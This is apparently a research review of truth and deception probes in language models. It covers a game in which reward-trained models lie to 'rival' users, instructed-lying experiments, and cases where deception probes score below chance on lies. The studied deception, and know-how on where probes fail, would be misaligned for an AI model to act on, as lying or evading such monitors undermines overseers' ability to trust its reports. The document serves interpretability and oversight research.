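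The example also doesn't show that a probe finds knowledge. We say the woman knows the name because she can recognise it and later says it. If she could never do either, but a brain scan could still decode the name, we would be more inclined to call it a leftover trace than something she knows. A probe on its own provides the same kind of evidence as the scan.

A model that states the fact under another prompt comes closer to the woman's case, but the second answer might come from a different part of the model from the one the probe reads, as it would if the model stored the fact twice. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the same direction carries the fact when the model answers correctly, and that changing the direction in that case changes the answer as the fact predicts.

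## Does the probe measure truth or a label that coincided with it?

Levinstein and Herrmann listed several properties that nearly coincide with truth, such as being commonly believed. Another is being the answer the model is supposed to give in that situation. Researchers usually train truth probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting either truth or this other property.

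The truth and the label stop matching when a model has a reason to lie, which is also when people would most like a truth probe to work. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested whether a probe's failure in this situation can come from the labels used to train it, rather than from the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it.

### A game with allies and rivals

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. The user's message also assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter.

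Every trial has four labels. If the bit is 1 and the code is the one above, they are:

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the value the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if the correct letter comes first in the alphabet, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Model's answer | the value of the letter the model prefers | depends on the model | depends on the model |

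The code changes at random from trial to trial, so the letter is almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer (the correlation was between −0.048 and −0.012 in the main runs). If the model answered with the digit itself, a probe for the prescribed answer might only be detecting the next token.

Some of the models learned the game by reinforcement learning. The original rewards were +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth. Other models had no such training and were only instructed to lie to rivals. Linear probes read the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

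### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

On every ally trial, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same number. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth therefore gets the same data as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always 1 minus the truth, so scoring this one probe for the prescribed answer instead of the truth exchanges the two labels. Every pair of trials with different bits that was in the right order is then in the wrong order, and a tie counts as half either way. This gives

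AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

Suppose the probe gives scores of −2 and 2 to two rival trials whose true bit is 1, and scores of 1 and 3 to two whose true bit is 0. Of the four pairs that combine a trial from each group, only one has the higher score on the trial whose true bit is 1 (2 against 1), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is the opposite bit on rival trials, so its AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs sum to 1 for any scores, so measuring their sum only checks the code.

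A probe with an AUROC of 0.01 for truth ranks the trials almost perfectly backwards, so unlike a probe that scores 0.5, it must be reading something closely tied to the truth. We can't tell from the ally trials whether it is reading the truth or the prescribed answer.

A small change to the two-number model from the first section shows how a probe's ranking can be reversed. Let the activation be (t, 3a), where t is the truth and a the planned answer, each +1 or −1. On ally trials a = t, so the activation is either (1, 3) or (−1, −3), and a probe trained on these might learn the weights (1, 3). On rival trials a = −t, so the probe scores 1 − 9 = −8 when t = 1 and +8 when t = −1. The ranking is reversed even though the first number still holds the truth. If the second number were 0.5a instead of 3a, a probe with weights (1, 0.5) would score 0.75 and −0.75 on the same trials, and the ranking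 would be right. Whether the ranking reverses therefore depends on which of the two signals is stronger.

Bürger and colleagues found the same arithmetic in negated statements. Jayabahu notes that affirmative statements correspond to allies, negated statements to rivals, and the polarity-sensitive direction to the prescribed answer.

### Training on both kinds of trial

Training on ally and rival trials together is the obvious remedy, because the two labels then disagree on about half of the examples. Jayabahu trained both kinds of probe on the same models' activations and tested them on about 150 held-out rival trials per run. The AUROCs are for predicting truth from last-layer activations.

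| Model | Lies to rivals (%) | Truthful to allies (%) | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (3 runs) | 100 | 99.8–100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100 | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6 | 99.4 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 100 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7 | 99.6 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
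| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5 | 100 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5 | 100 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is the main result. This Gemma model lied on every rival trial, and a conventional truth probe ranked those trials almost perfectly backwards, but a differently trained probe could still read the true bit. Only Gemma learned the whole game under the original training recipe. Llama and Qwen needed changes to the training settings or the rewards.

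At the last layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the directions of the mixed-trained and ally-trained probes was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed-trained probe isn't just the ally-trained one with its sign reversed, which would give −1. A linear probe also couldn't get this result by combining the prescribed answer with whether the user is an ally. The truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of those two inputs can express that rule.

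In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe read the truth correctly in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. We would expect this if the planned answer becomes the stronger signal as the model gets closer to giving it.

The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. These models told allies the truth but gave every rival the same value, although the game prescribed the opposite of the truth. That value was false about half the time by coincidence. In the toy model, a constant planned answer adds the same amount to every rival's score, so the truth determines the ranking. The models' ally-trained probes did rank the trials correctly, which suggests that such probes read the answer the model is about to give rather than the one the game prescribes. This evidence is indirect because Jayabahu didn't compare the two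 answers on trials where the model made mistakes. The instructed Gemma model also fits the explanation less well, since it told about a fifth of rivals the truth and its ally-trained probe still scored 0.015.

### What the mixed-trained probe reads

The mixed-trained probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained ones about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. But too little data would normally leave a probe near 0.5, not near 0, and adding more ally trials wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

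A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed-trained probe on the reward-trained Gemma already scored 1.000 at layer 4, so it may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model computed. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. One prompt puts 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and sets the bit to 1 if P holds fewer items than Q. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the numbers.

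In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-trained probe could read this bit only in later layers, staying near chance up to layer 16 and reaching 1.000 by layer 24. The probe doesn't seem to have done the comparison itself, because in a related run, separate probes at layer 8 could perfectly read which queue was larger and which way the rule went, while a probe for the bit scored 0.442. So the model seems to compute the bit somewhere in its middle layers. However, this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to teach a model the whole game with an inferred bit, so nobody has reproduced the main result for a fact that the model must work out.

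The results also don't show that the model uses the bit as represented along the mixed-trained probe's direction. Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma, which never told a rival the truth, along this direction. Pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation changed none of 1,000 answers, and pushes of up to 1.35 times that length changed at most two. Since the model started with no truthful answers to rivals, this test could only detect an increase in truthful answers. In the instructed Gemma, large pushes along the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers on rival trials with a true bit of 1 over a range of 0.161 to 0.929, compared with 0.365 to 0.524 for the mixed-trained direction.

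The probe that read the truth better therefore had less influence on the answer, at least at that layer. This may be because the ally-trained direction overlaps more with the planned answer. But each push had the same sign on every trial, so it may have made the model more likely to say 1 whatever the truth was. Erasing the mixed-trained direction was also inconclusive, because the model's behaviour stayed the same but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained.

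### Refitted and frozen probes

Two probes that score perfectly on ally trials can disagree completely on rival trials. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, without changing its weights, and had it answer with the digit itself. Jayabahu trained a new probe on each version's ally trials, and also trained a single probe on one reference version's ally trials and applied it, frozen, to the other 14.

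The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across wordings, while the frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for the most forceful wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial for that wording correctly. Both probes were applied to the same activations from the same trials, so the difference must come from the probes and not from the wording making the model hide the truth.

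How often the model lied doesn't explain the spread either. With two of the wordings, the model lied on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. This is a problem for any study that trains a new probe before and after changing a model and treats the difference in scores as a change in what the model represents.

Freezing the probe isn't always better, because a low score may only mean that the information lies along a different direction in the new task. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-trained probe from the game with a stated bit to the inferred bit in the reward-trained Gemma, it scored as low as 0.282, while a probe trained on the inferred bit reached 1.000.

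The game is artificial, with one-letter answers and a bit that the experimenter chooses. It doesn't show that perfect aliasing caused any earlier failure of a deception probe, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that it does. Two earlier papers had reported AUROCs of about 0.37 for such probes, with different labels and data. The game still seems to establish the narrower conclusion that a truth probe trained only where the model should be honest can score below chance on lies while the truth remains decodable.

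### Instructions to lie

The same ambiguity affects experiments with ordinary facts. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements True or False under three prompts. They told the model to be truthful in one, gave no such instruction in another, and told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly in the third. The statements included those Bürger and colleagues had used.

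Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97.1% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10.3% under the deceptive one. It followed the deceptive prompt less often on negated statements, where its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 32.4%. Mistral 7B still labelled 92.2% of affirmative statements correctly under the deceptive prompt, so not every model followed it.

Long and colleagues then trained probes on the activation just before the answer, in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, to predict the label the prompt called for. At layer 16 of Llama, the better of their two probing methods was 82.6% accurate under the truthful prompt, 85.6% under the neutral one and 79.2% under the deceptive one. They conclude that the deceptive prompt leaves the factual signal intact and that later layers reverse the answer.

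These numbers alone can't support that conclusion. Long and colleagues say that a single boundary predicts the label under all three prompts, but they trained a separate probe for each prompt. The label is the truth under the truthful prompt and its opposite under the deceptive prompt, so a probe that predicts the deceptive label with 79.2% accuracy also predicts the truth with 79.2% accuracy once we reverse its output. Within either prompt, we can't tell whether the probe reads a record of the fact or a plan to say "True" or "False". Training one probe on both prompts, as in the mixed condition of the ally and rival game, would have separated the two. Long and colleagues' account may still be right, but they acknowledge that their probes can't establish it causally.

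They also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, to see what changes inside the models when the instruction changes. They averaged each feature over a whole dataset under each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and neutral prompts were close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer, while those for the deceptive prompt diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Some features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

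Long and colleagues describe these features as associated with deception, but the difference in their averages between honest and deceptive prompts more likely reflects the instruction itself. About half of the statements in these datasets are true, so a feature that meant "this statement is true" or "I will answer True" would have roughly the same average under both prompts.

Lie detectors often have this problem, because researchers train many of them to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" in situations where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. If the model lies at a rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the labels agree at a rate of

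½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

A perfectly obedient model never lies under honest instructions (d₁ = 0) and always lies under deceptive ones (d₂ = 1), so the labels for instruction and lying always agree and no test on its answers can distinguish them. Across five wordings of the instructions, Gemma lied 12.1% of the time under the honest ones and 85.0% under the deceptive ones, so the labels agreed about 86.5% of the time. Jayabahu used the cases where Gemma disobeyed to test probes trained on four wordings, checking whether they could separate lies from truthful answers under the deceptive version of the fifth. Only two of the wordings had enough cases of both kinds, and in a larger run the last-layer AUROCs for them were 0.607 and 0.080. Probes trained this way don't consistently track lying.

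### Truth given the context

A statement's truth can also coincide with whether it follows from the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, separated the two by putting premises before the statement that the probe reads. In one prompt, they gave the premise that a picture description, "Four children are playing in some water", is correct, followed by the statement that "The children are wet" is correct. In other prompts, they called the premise incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated premise or random letters, or left it out. A second dataset used school science questions, with premises that supported the right answer and contradicted a wrong one.

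They trained several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo models, some on prompts with premises and others on prompts without them. The table covers the most accurate logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B and shows the average probability they gave to answers to the science questions.

| Training prompts | Supporting premise | No premise | Contradicting premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
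| With premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Even a probe trained without premises responded to them in the right direction. But irrelevant text also changed its reading. A premise of random letters changed it 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

A probe for truth alone shouldn't react to random letters, but the model's own output had almost the same weakness. Schouten and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect". Random letters changed it 0.96 times as much as a real premise did, and unrelated premises 0.90 times as much. The probes may therefore be accurately reading how the model evaluates the statement, and reacting to random letters because the model itself is influenced by irrelevant text.

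If a prompt labels a premise "incorrect", a model that relies on its own knowledge should evaluate the conclusion as if the label weren't there, while a model that accepts the label should no longer treat a supporting premise as support for the conclusion. In its later layers, the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions leaned further towards accepting the label than the base version did. A probe may therefore come closer to measuring whether a statement is true according to the text than whether it is true.

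Schouten and colleagues next tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects the conclusion. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" by the average distance between true and false statements. They then read the conclusion with a probe along the same direction. The probe's probability fell by at most about ten percentage points for conclusions that the premises supported, and rose for conclusions that the premises contradicted.

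The two kinds of conclusion moved in opposite directions, each as it should if the premise had become less credible. If the push had simply leaked from the premise into later positions, both should have moved towards "false". The model therefore appears to use the premise's position along the direction when it evaluates what follows. The effect was modest, and smaller along the logistic regression direction than along the mass-mean direction. The experiment also measured a probe's reading of the conclusion, not the model's answer.

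### Layer, wording and difficulty

Which labels a probe confuses with truth depends partly on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified new statements of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but those from the middle layers did not.

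The pattern that Bürger and colleagues found changes with the model's depth. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. A probe trained on affirmative statements is therefore most misleading in early layers, while Jayabahu's ally-trained probes went wrong in late ones. The middle layers look safest, and Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues found the same in 2024 with models trained to err in certain contexts.

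A probe's direction can also depend on whether the prompt asks if the statement is correct. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, negations and pairs of facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The angle alone doesn't prove that the probes read different information, since a model can store the same information in several directions. But probes trained on bare statements also did much worse at certain layers when the prompt included the question. Probes trained with different wordings of the question were well aligned with each other.

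Including the question in the prompt may make truth coincide with the model's planned answer, because a model that answers correctly says "yes" when the statement is true. Arithmetic probes also transferred better to facts about cities when the prompt included a question. For probes trained on sums with one operation, the average AUROC at layer 25 rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The model could represent truth the same way in both domains, or the probes could be reading a planned "yes", which is the same for arithmetic and geography. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

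Other tests kept the subject the same but made the statements harder to check. One task says that exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country, which the model can check as two separate facts. Another makes a similar claim about five cities, so the model has to count. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations similarly scored below 0.65 on three.

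Harder statements are also longer, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, a researcher with only the two-city probe might conclude from its score of 0.57 that Llama can't distinguish correct counts from incorrect ones, even though its activations hold a good deal of information about the difference.

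## Is the unstated knowledge already present in the output probabilities?

When a probe gets more questions right than the model does, the extra information may already be in the model's output probabilities. A model normally answers with whichever of YES and NO has the higher logit, which discards the size of the difference. If the model gives NO a higher probability on false statements than on true ones, but always a lower probability than YES, it will answer YES every time. Anyone who can see the logits can still tell the true statements from the false ones without a probe.

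In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that knowledge already present in the output probabilities explains most of the gap between a probe and a model's answers in a task about logical arguments. It seems to explain much less of the gap on factual questions.

### A model that always says YES

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 patterns of argument, each applied to 20 subjects. A language model wrote an invalid version of each conclusion by changing one thing, usually adding or removing a negation.

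Qwen3-0.6B output YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also output YES for another 503 invalid conclusions, which the researchers generated with fixed rules. Yet a linear probe on its layer-18 activations had an AUROC of 0.964 on argument patterns excluded from the probe's training. The YES–NO logit margin, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887.

A score can rank statements well and still produce the same answer every time. Suppose the margins for two valid conclusions are 7 and 6, and those for two invalid ones are 4 and 3. Both valid conclusions score higher than both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. But all four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and is right twice. Even at a margin of 3, YES is about 20 times as probable as NO. Subtracting 5 from every margin gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which makes all four answers right. The original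 margins have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so their mean is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

In Qwen3-0.6B, the centre was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 patterns of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, which accepts a conclusion only if YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, though it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

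The probe's own accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the threshold closed about 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It raised accuracy to 81.9% and moved the centre of the margins from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero. The margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the threshold rather than by making the model better at logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%.

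The offset also explains much of the effect of wording. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, using five models from three families. Accuracy was lower the further the margins were centred from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations the answers were no better than guesses. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also had an offset, so training the model to follow instructions isn't the source.

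Only some earlier comparisons between probes and answers allowed for this. Burns and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for prompting, and CCS then had little average advantage over prompting outside T5. Probes can have the same problem. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes ranked medical statements well, but for one model the best cut-off on the probe's output ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of language.

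### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information about the truth. Comparing the logit margin with a probe shows which reason applies.

| | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a better threshold or worked examples |
| Concealment | near 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
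| Absence | low | low | nothing |

Real cases can be mixtures. Qwen3-0.6B's answers fail mainly through miscalibration, but the probe's remaining advantage of 0.076 over the margin counts as a small amount of concealment. This advantage shrinks in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
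| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The 8B model's free answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that concealment shrinks with scale, but the difference between the probe's and the margin's scores has to be small when both are close to 1. In the 0.6B model, the margin misranks 11.3% of pairs and the probe 3.6%. In the 8B model, the margin misranks 2.0% and the probe 1.1%, so the probe's error rate is still about 45% lower. On the 82 trials that the 4B model answered wrongly, a probe was right 63.4% of the time.

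Not every failure fits the three categories. When the models had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, so no threshold could separate them correctly.

Some invalid conclusions are implausible by themselves, so a high AUROC here doesn't necessarily mean that the model evaluated the logic. A probe trained on activations from the conclusion alone scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For invalid conclusions that used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model computes something about whether the premises support the conclusion. Villuri and colleagues report these checks only for the probe, so the margin may depend more or less on plausibility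 than the probe does.

They removed plausibility as a cue in a task about an ant that moves around a grid. The prompt lists the ant's moves and proposes a final position. Each wrong position is the right one for some other list of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little sign of the knowledge in either. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

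How much of the hidden knowledge reaches the logits depends on the task, even within the same model. On the logic task, the margin's lead over guessing was 83% as large as the probe's (0.387 against 0.464). On the short mazes, it was only 43% as large (0.087 against 0.204), which is a problem for the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits.

### Answers that the model writes itself

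Verification questions make the comparison straightforward because the only possible answers are YES and NO. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how Orgad and colleagues tested probes. Two other language models judged whether each conclusion was right.

In the 4B model, a classifier based on ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did. The classifier's AUROC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818 under strict judging, compared with 0.970 and 0.837 under lenient judging. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so a reader could see from the text that the answer was probably wrong. Even before the model began to write, four features of the problem, including the number of premises, predicted success on new patterns of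 argument better than any probe did.

Poor labels can make a probe look better than it is. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion, 15.7% of answers passed, compared with 5.5% under strict judging. With these keyword-based labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the visible features scored 0.870. Keyword overlap depends partly on factors such as length, so a probe that detects length will seem to detect correctness, and this misleading result can carry over to new arguments.

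These results don't refute the earlier studies of free-form answers, because Villuri and colleagues used their own task, where wrong answers look different from right ones. A wrong place name usually looks as complete as a right one, so length and format probably didn't help Orgad and colleagues' probe much when it chose Blaenavon over Caerleon.

### Why factual questions give a different result

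A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found between their probe and the output probabilities, because their measure compares candidate answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking. The probe also beat P(True), their best output-based score, which comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues consider a probe a real discovery if it beats the logit margin and similar baselines, and this result comes close to that standard.

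Task difficulty explains the disagreement better than model size does. Size doesn't account for it because Gekhman and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on the logic task the probe had almost no advantage in an 8B model. That 8B model got 94% of the logic questions right when limited to YES or NO, which left little unstated knowledge for the probe to find. The models in the factual test answered only about 21% of questions correctly. The probe also had a larger advantage on the short mazes, where Qwen3-0.6B was only partly competent, than on any of the logic tests.

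Another difference is that a logic prompt contains all the information the model needs, while a question about an obscure author requires the model to recall a fact from its parameters. That recall may be strong enough for a trained probe to detect but have little effect on the logits.

The choice of wrong answers may also have put the output scores at a disadvantage. The wrong candidates were the model's own samples, so it gave them a fair amount of probability, while it nearly always gives a low probability to the right answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand. Generation probability is bound to do badly on questions with these added answers. P(True) could also suffer if a model tends to endorse the answers it would give. Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, did not select their invalid conclusions based on what the model preferred.

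Finally, unlike the output scores, the probe was trained on labelled examples. P(True) is the probability of a single option and ignores the probability of the opposite option, so even the difference between the two might rank answers differently. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier that combines several output scores and is trained on the same examples as the probe.

Fitting the output measure made a difference in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicted when a language model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe clearly beat several text-based methods, but its AUROC was only 0.033 higher than that of a fitted measure of how spread out the output probabilities were (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). With only 135 groups of problems, the result is consistent with either a real advantage or none.

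### Right answers among the top five tokens

Another way to look for unstated knowledge in the output is to check whether the right answer is among the model's most probable tokens, even when it isn't the top one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with factual questions. On questions from DBpedia, a general collection of facts, LLaMA3-8B's most probable token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, but at least one of its top five tokens matched 57.9% of the time. In the paper's example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives Olympia a high score.

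They take this as evidence that models store many facts they don't state. But a model that has learned only what kind of answer fits could get similar scores. If a question has nine equally plausible answers, one guess will be right 11% of the time, and five different guesses will include the right answer 56% of the time. To show stored knowledge, the top-five score would have to beat this kind of guessing.

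The scoring rule makes it even easier to guess correctly, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. "San" would count for San Francisco even if the model were about to write "San Diego".

Comparisons between models also suggest that varied guesses raise the score. With the top 100 tokens and the most popular entities, LLaMA3-8B scored 69.7% on film questions and LLaMA3-70B only 56.9%. Tao and colleagues infer that larger models don't necessarily store more knowledge. It seems at least as likely that the smaller model's top 100 tokens covered a wider range of possible answers.

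Part of the gap between the top-one and top-five scores comes from the prompt, which allowed the models to answer "unsure". When the researchers blocked that reply, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia entities rose only from 9.8% to 13.6%, while LLaMA3-70B's rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some unstated answers were therefore ranked just below "unsure", but in the 8B model there were far fewer of these than the top-five score might imply. Gekhman and colleagues' ranking measure is a better test, because a model that scores nine answers as equally plausible cannot reliably rank the right one first.

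### Answers that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a much larger gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy than the one that remained on the logic task. They asked nine models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, whether one thing causes another in stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, probes trained on ordinary stories were 97% to 100% accurate, while the models' Yes or No answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

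Some of these models might have the same problem as Qwen3-0.6B. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered Yes to all 80 questions. Ding and Zhang don't report an AUROC for the logit margin, but their other figures rule out a threshold as the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of the questions, and Yes was correct for 47.5%. If its margin had ranked the questions perfectly, it would have wrongly answered Yes to 22.5% of the questions, for an accuracy of 77.5%. Its actual accuracy was 50%, about what a random ranking would give.

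This could be concealment if the probe reads the answer to the question. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label their probe predicts is partly confounded with the format of the question. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another, its average accuracy fell to 67%, and for some pairs of wordings it did no better than guessing. They built stricter tests that separated causation from correlation, and the probe generally did well on these. But Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B also answered correctly in all six versions of the main test, so that test offers no example of hidden knowledge.

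When Qwen2.5-7B was instead asked to choose which of two things caused the other, with the options labelled A and B, it was right 98.8% of the time. The right option seems always to have been A, so a preference for A could have helped. However, when the options were "Yes, it causes it" and "No, it doesn't", it chose A less than 40% of the time, even though A was right there too.

Ding and Zhang also changed activations in Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the model uses what they had found. They paired each question with its reverse, which asks whether the effect causes the cause, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed between the two. Removing the main direction along which the paired activations differ reduced this difference by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses the direction when it compares the two questions.

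That result is weak evidence about truth, however, because they removed the direction at the last layer, just before the model computes its logits. Deleting the main difference between two activations there will make the outputs more alike, whatever the difference represents. LEACE, which targets the label itself, reduced the difference by only 22%.

Setting each activation's position along the direction to a value typical of ordinary stories left accuracy at about 50%. This is only weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter, because every question got the same value whether its right answer was Yes or No. Ding and Zhang also treat changes smaller than about ten points as unresolved.

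They then took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole final activation with one from a matched ordinary story. The model then answered correctly 57% of the time, compared with 31% when the activation came from a random question. But only the conversion to logits follows the last layer, so the model gives the answer to the other story. The 57% is how often that answer was also correct for the original question, and it can't show that the model had the right answer and failed to express it.

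### Which information a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives better evidence that a model can represent something in a form that has little effect on what it reports. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to find directions that work in many contexts.

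They also extracted the typical activation pattern for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into two parts. One part combined up to 16 of the word directions and accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the other part was the remainder.

They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the concept for another along the small part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for a swap of the same size along the large part. When the researchers held the word directions at their original values, so that the large part couldn't influence them, the large part's effect fell to zero.

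Probes gave a similar result. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. The researchers built difference-of-means probes for such unstated concepts and tested them on 90 prompts. Swaps along the small part of the probe's direction changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swaps along the rest did so in 28% of cases, or 6% when the researchers held the word directions fixed. Most of what such a probe reads can therefore lie along directions that have little effect on the answer.

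The researchers chose the word directions for their effect on output, which gives those directions some built-in advantage. The experiments also used concepts such as sports and animals, so they don't show which part a truth probe reads.

The model may still use information outside the word directions. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the word directions, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines in roughly the right place, although the number of characters didn't appear along the word directions until the model was asked for it. A model can therefore write text using information that isn't available for it to report, and the output probabilities for one question may not reveal information that a different question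 would bring out.

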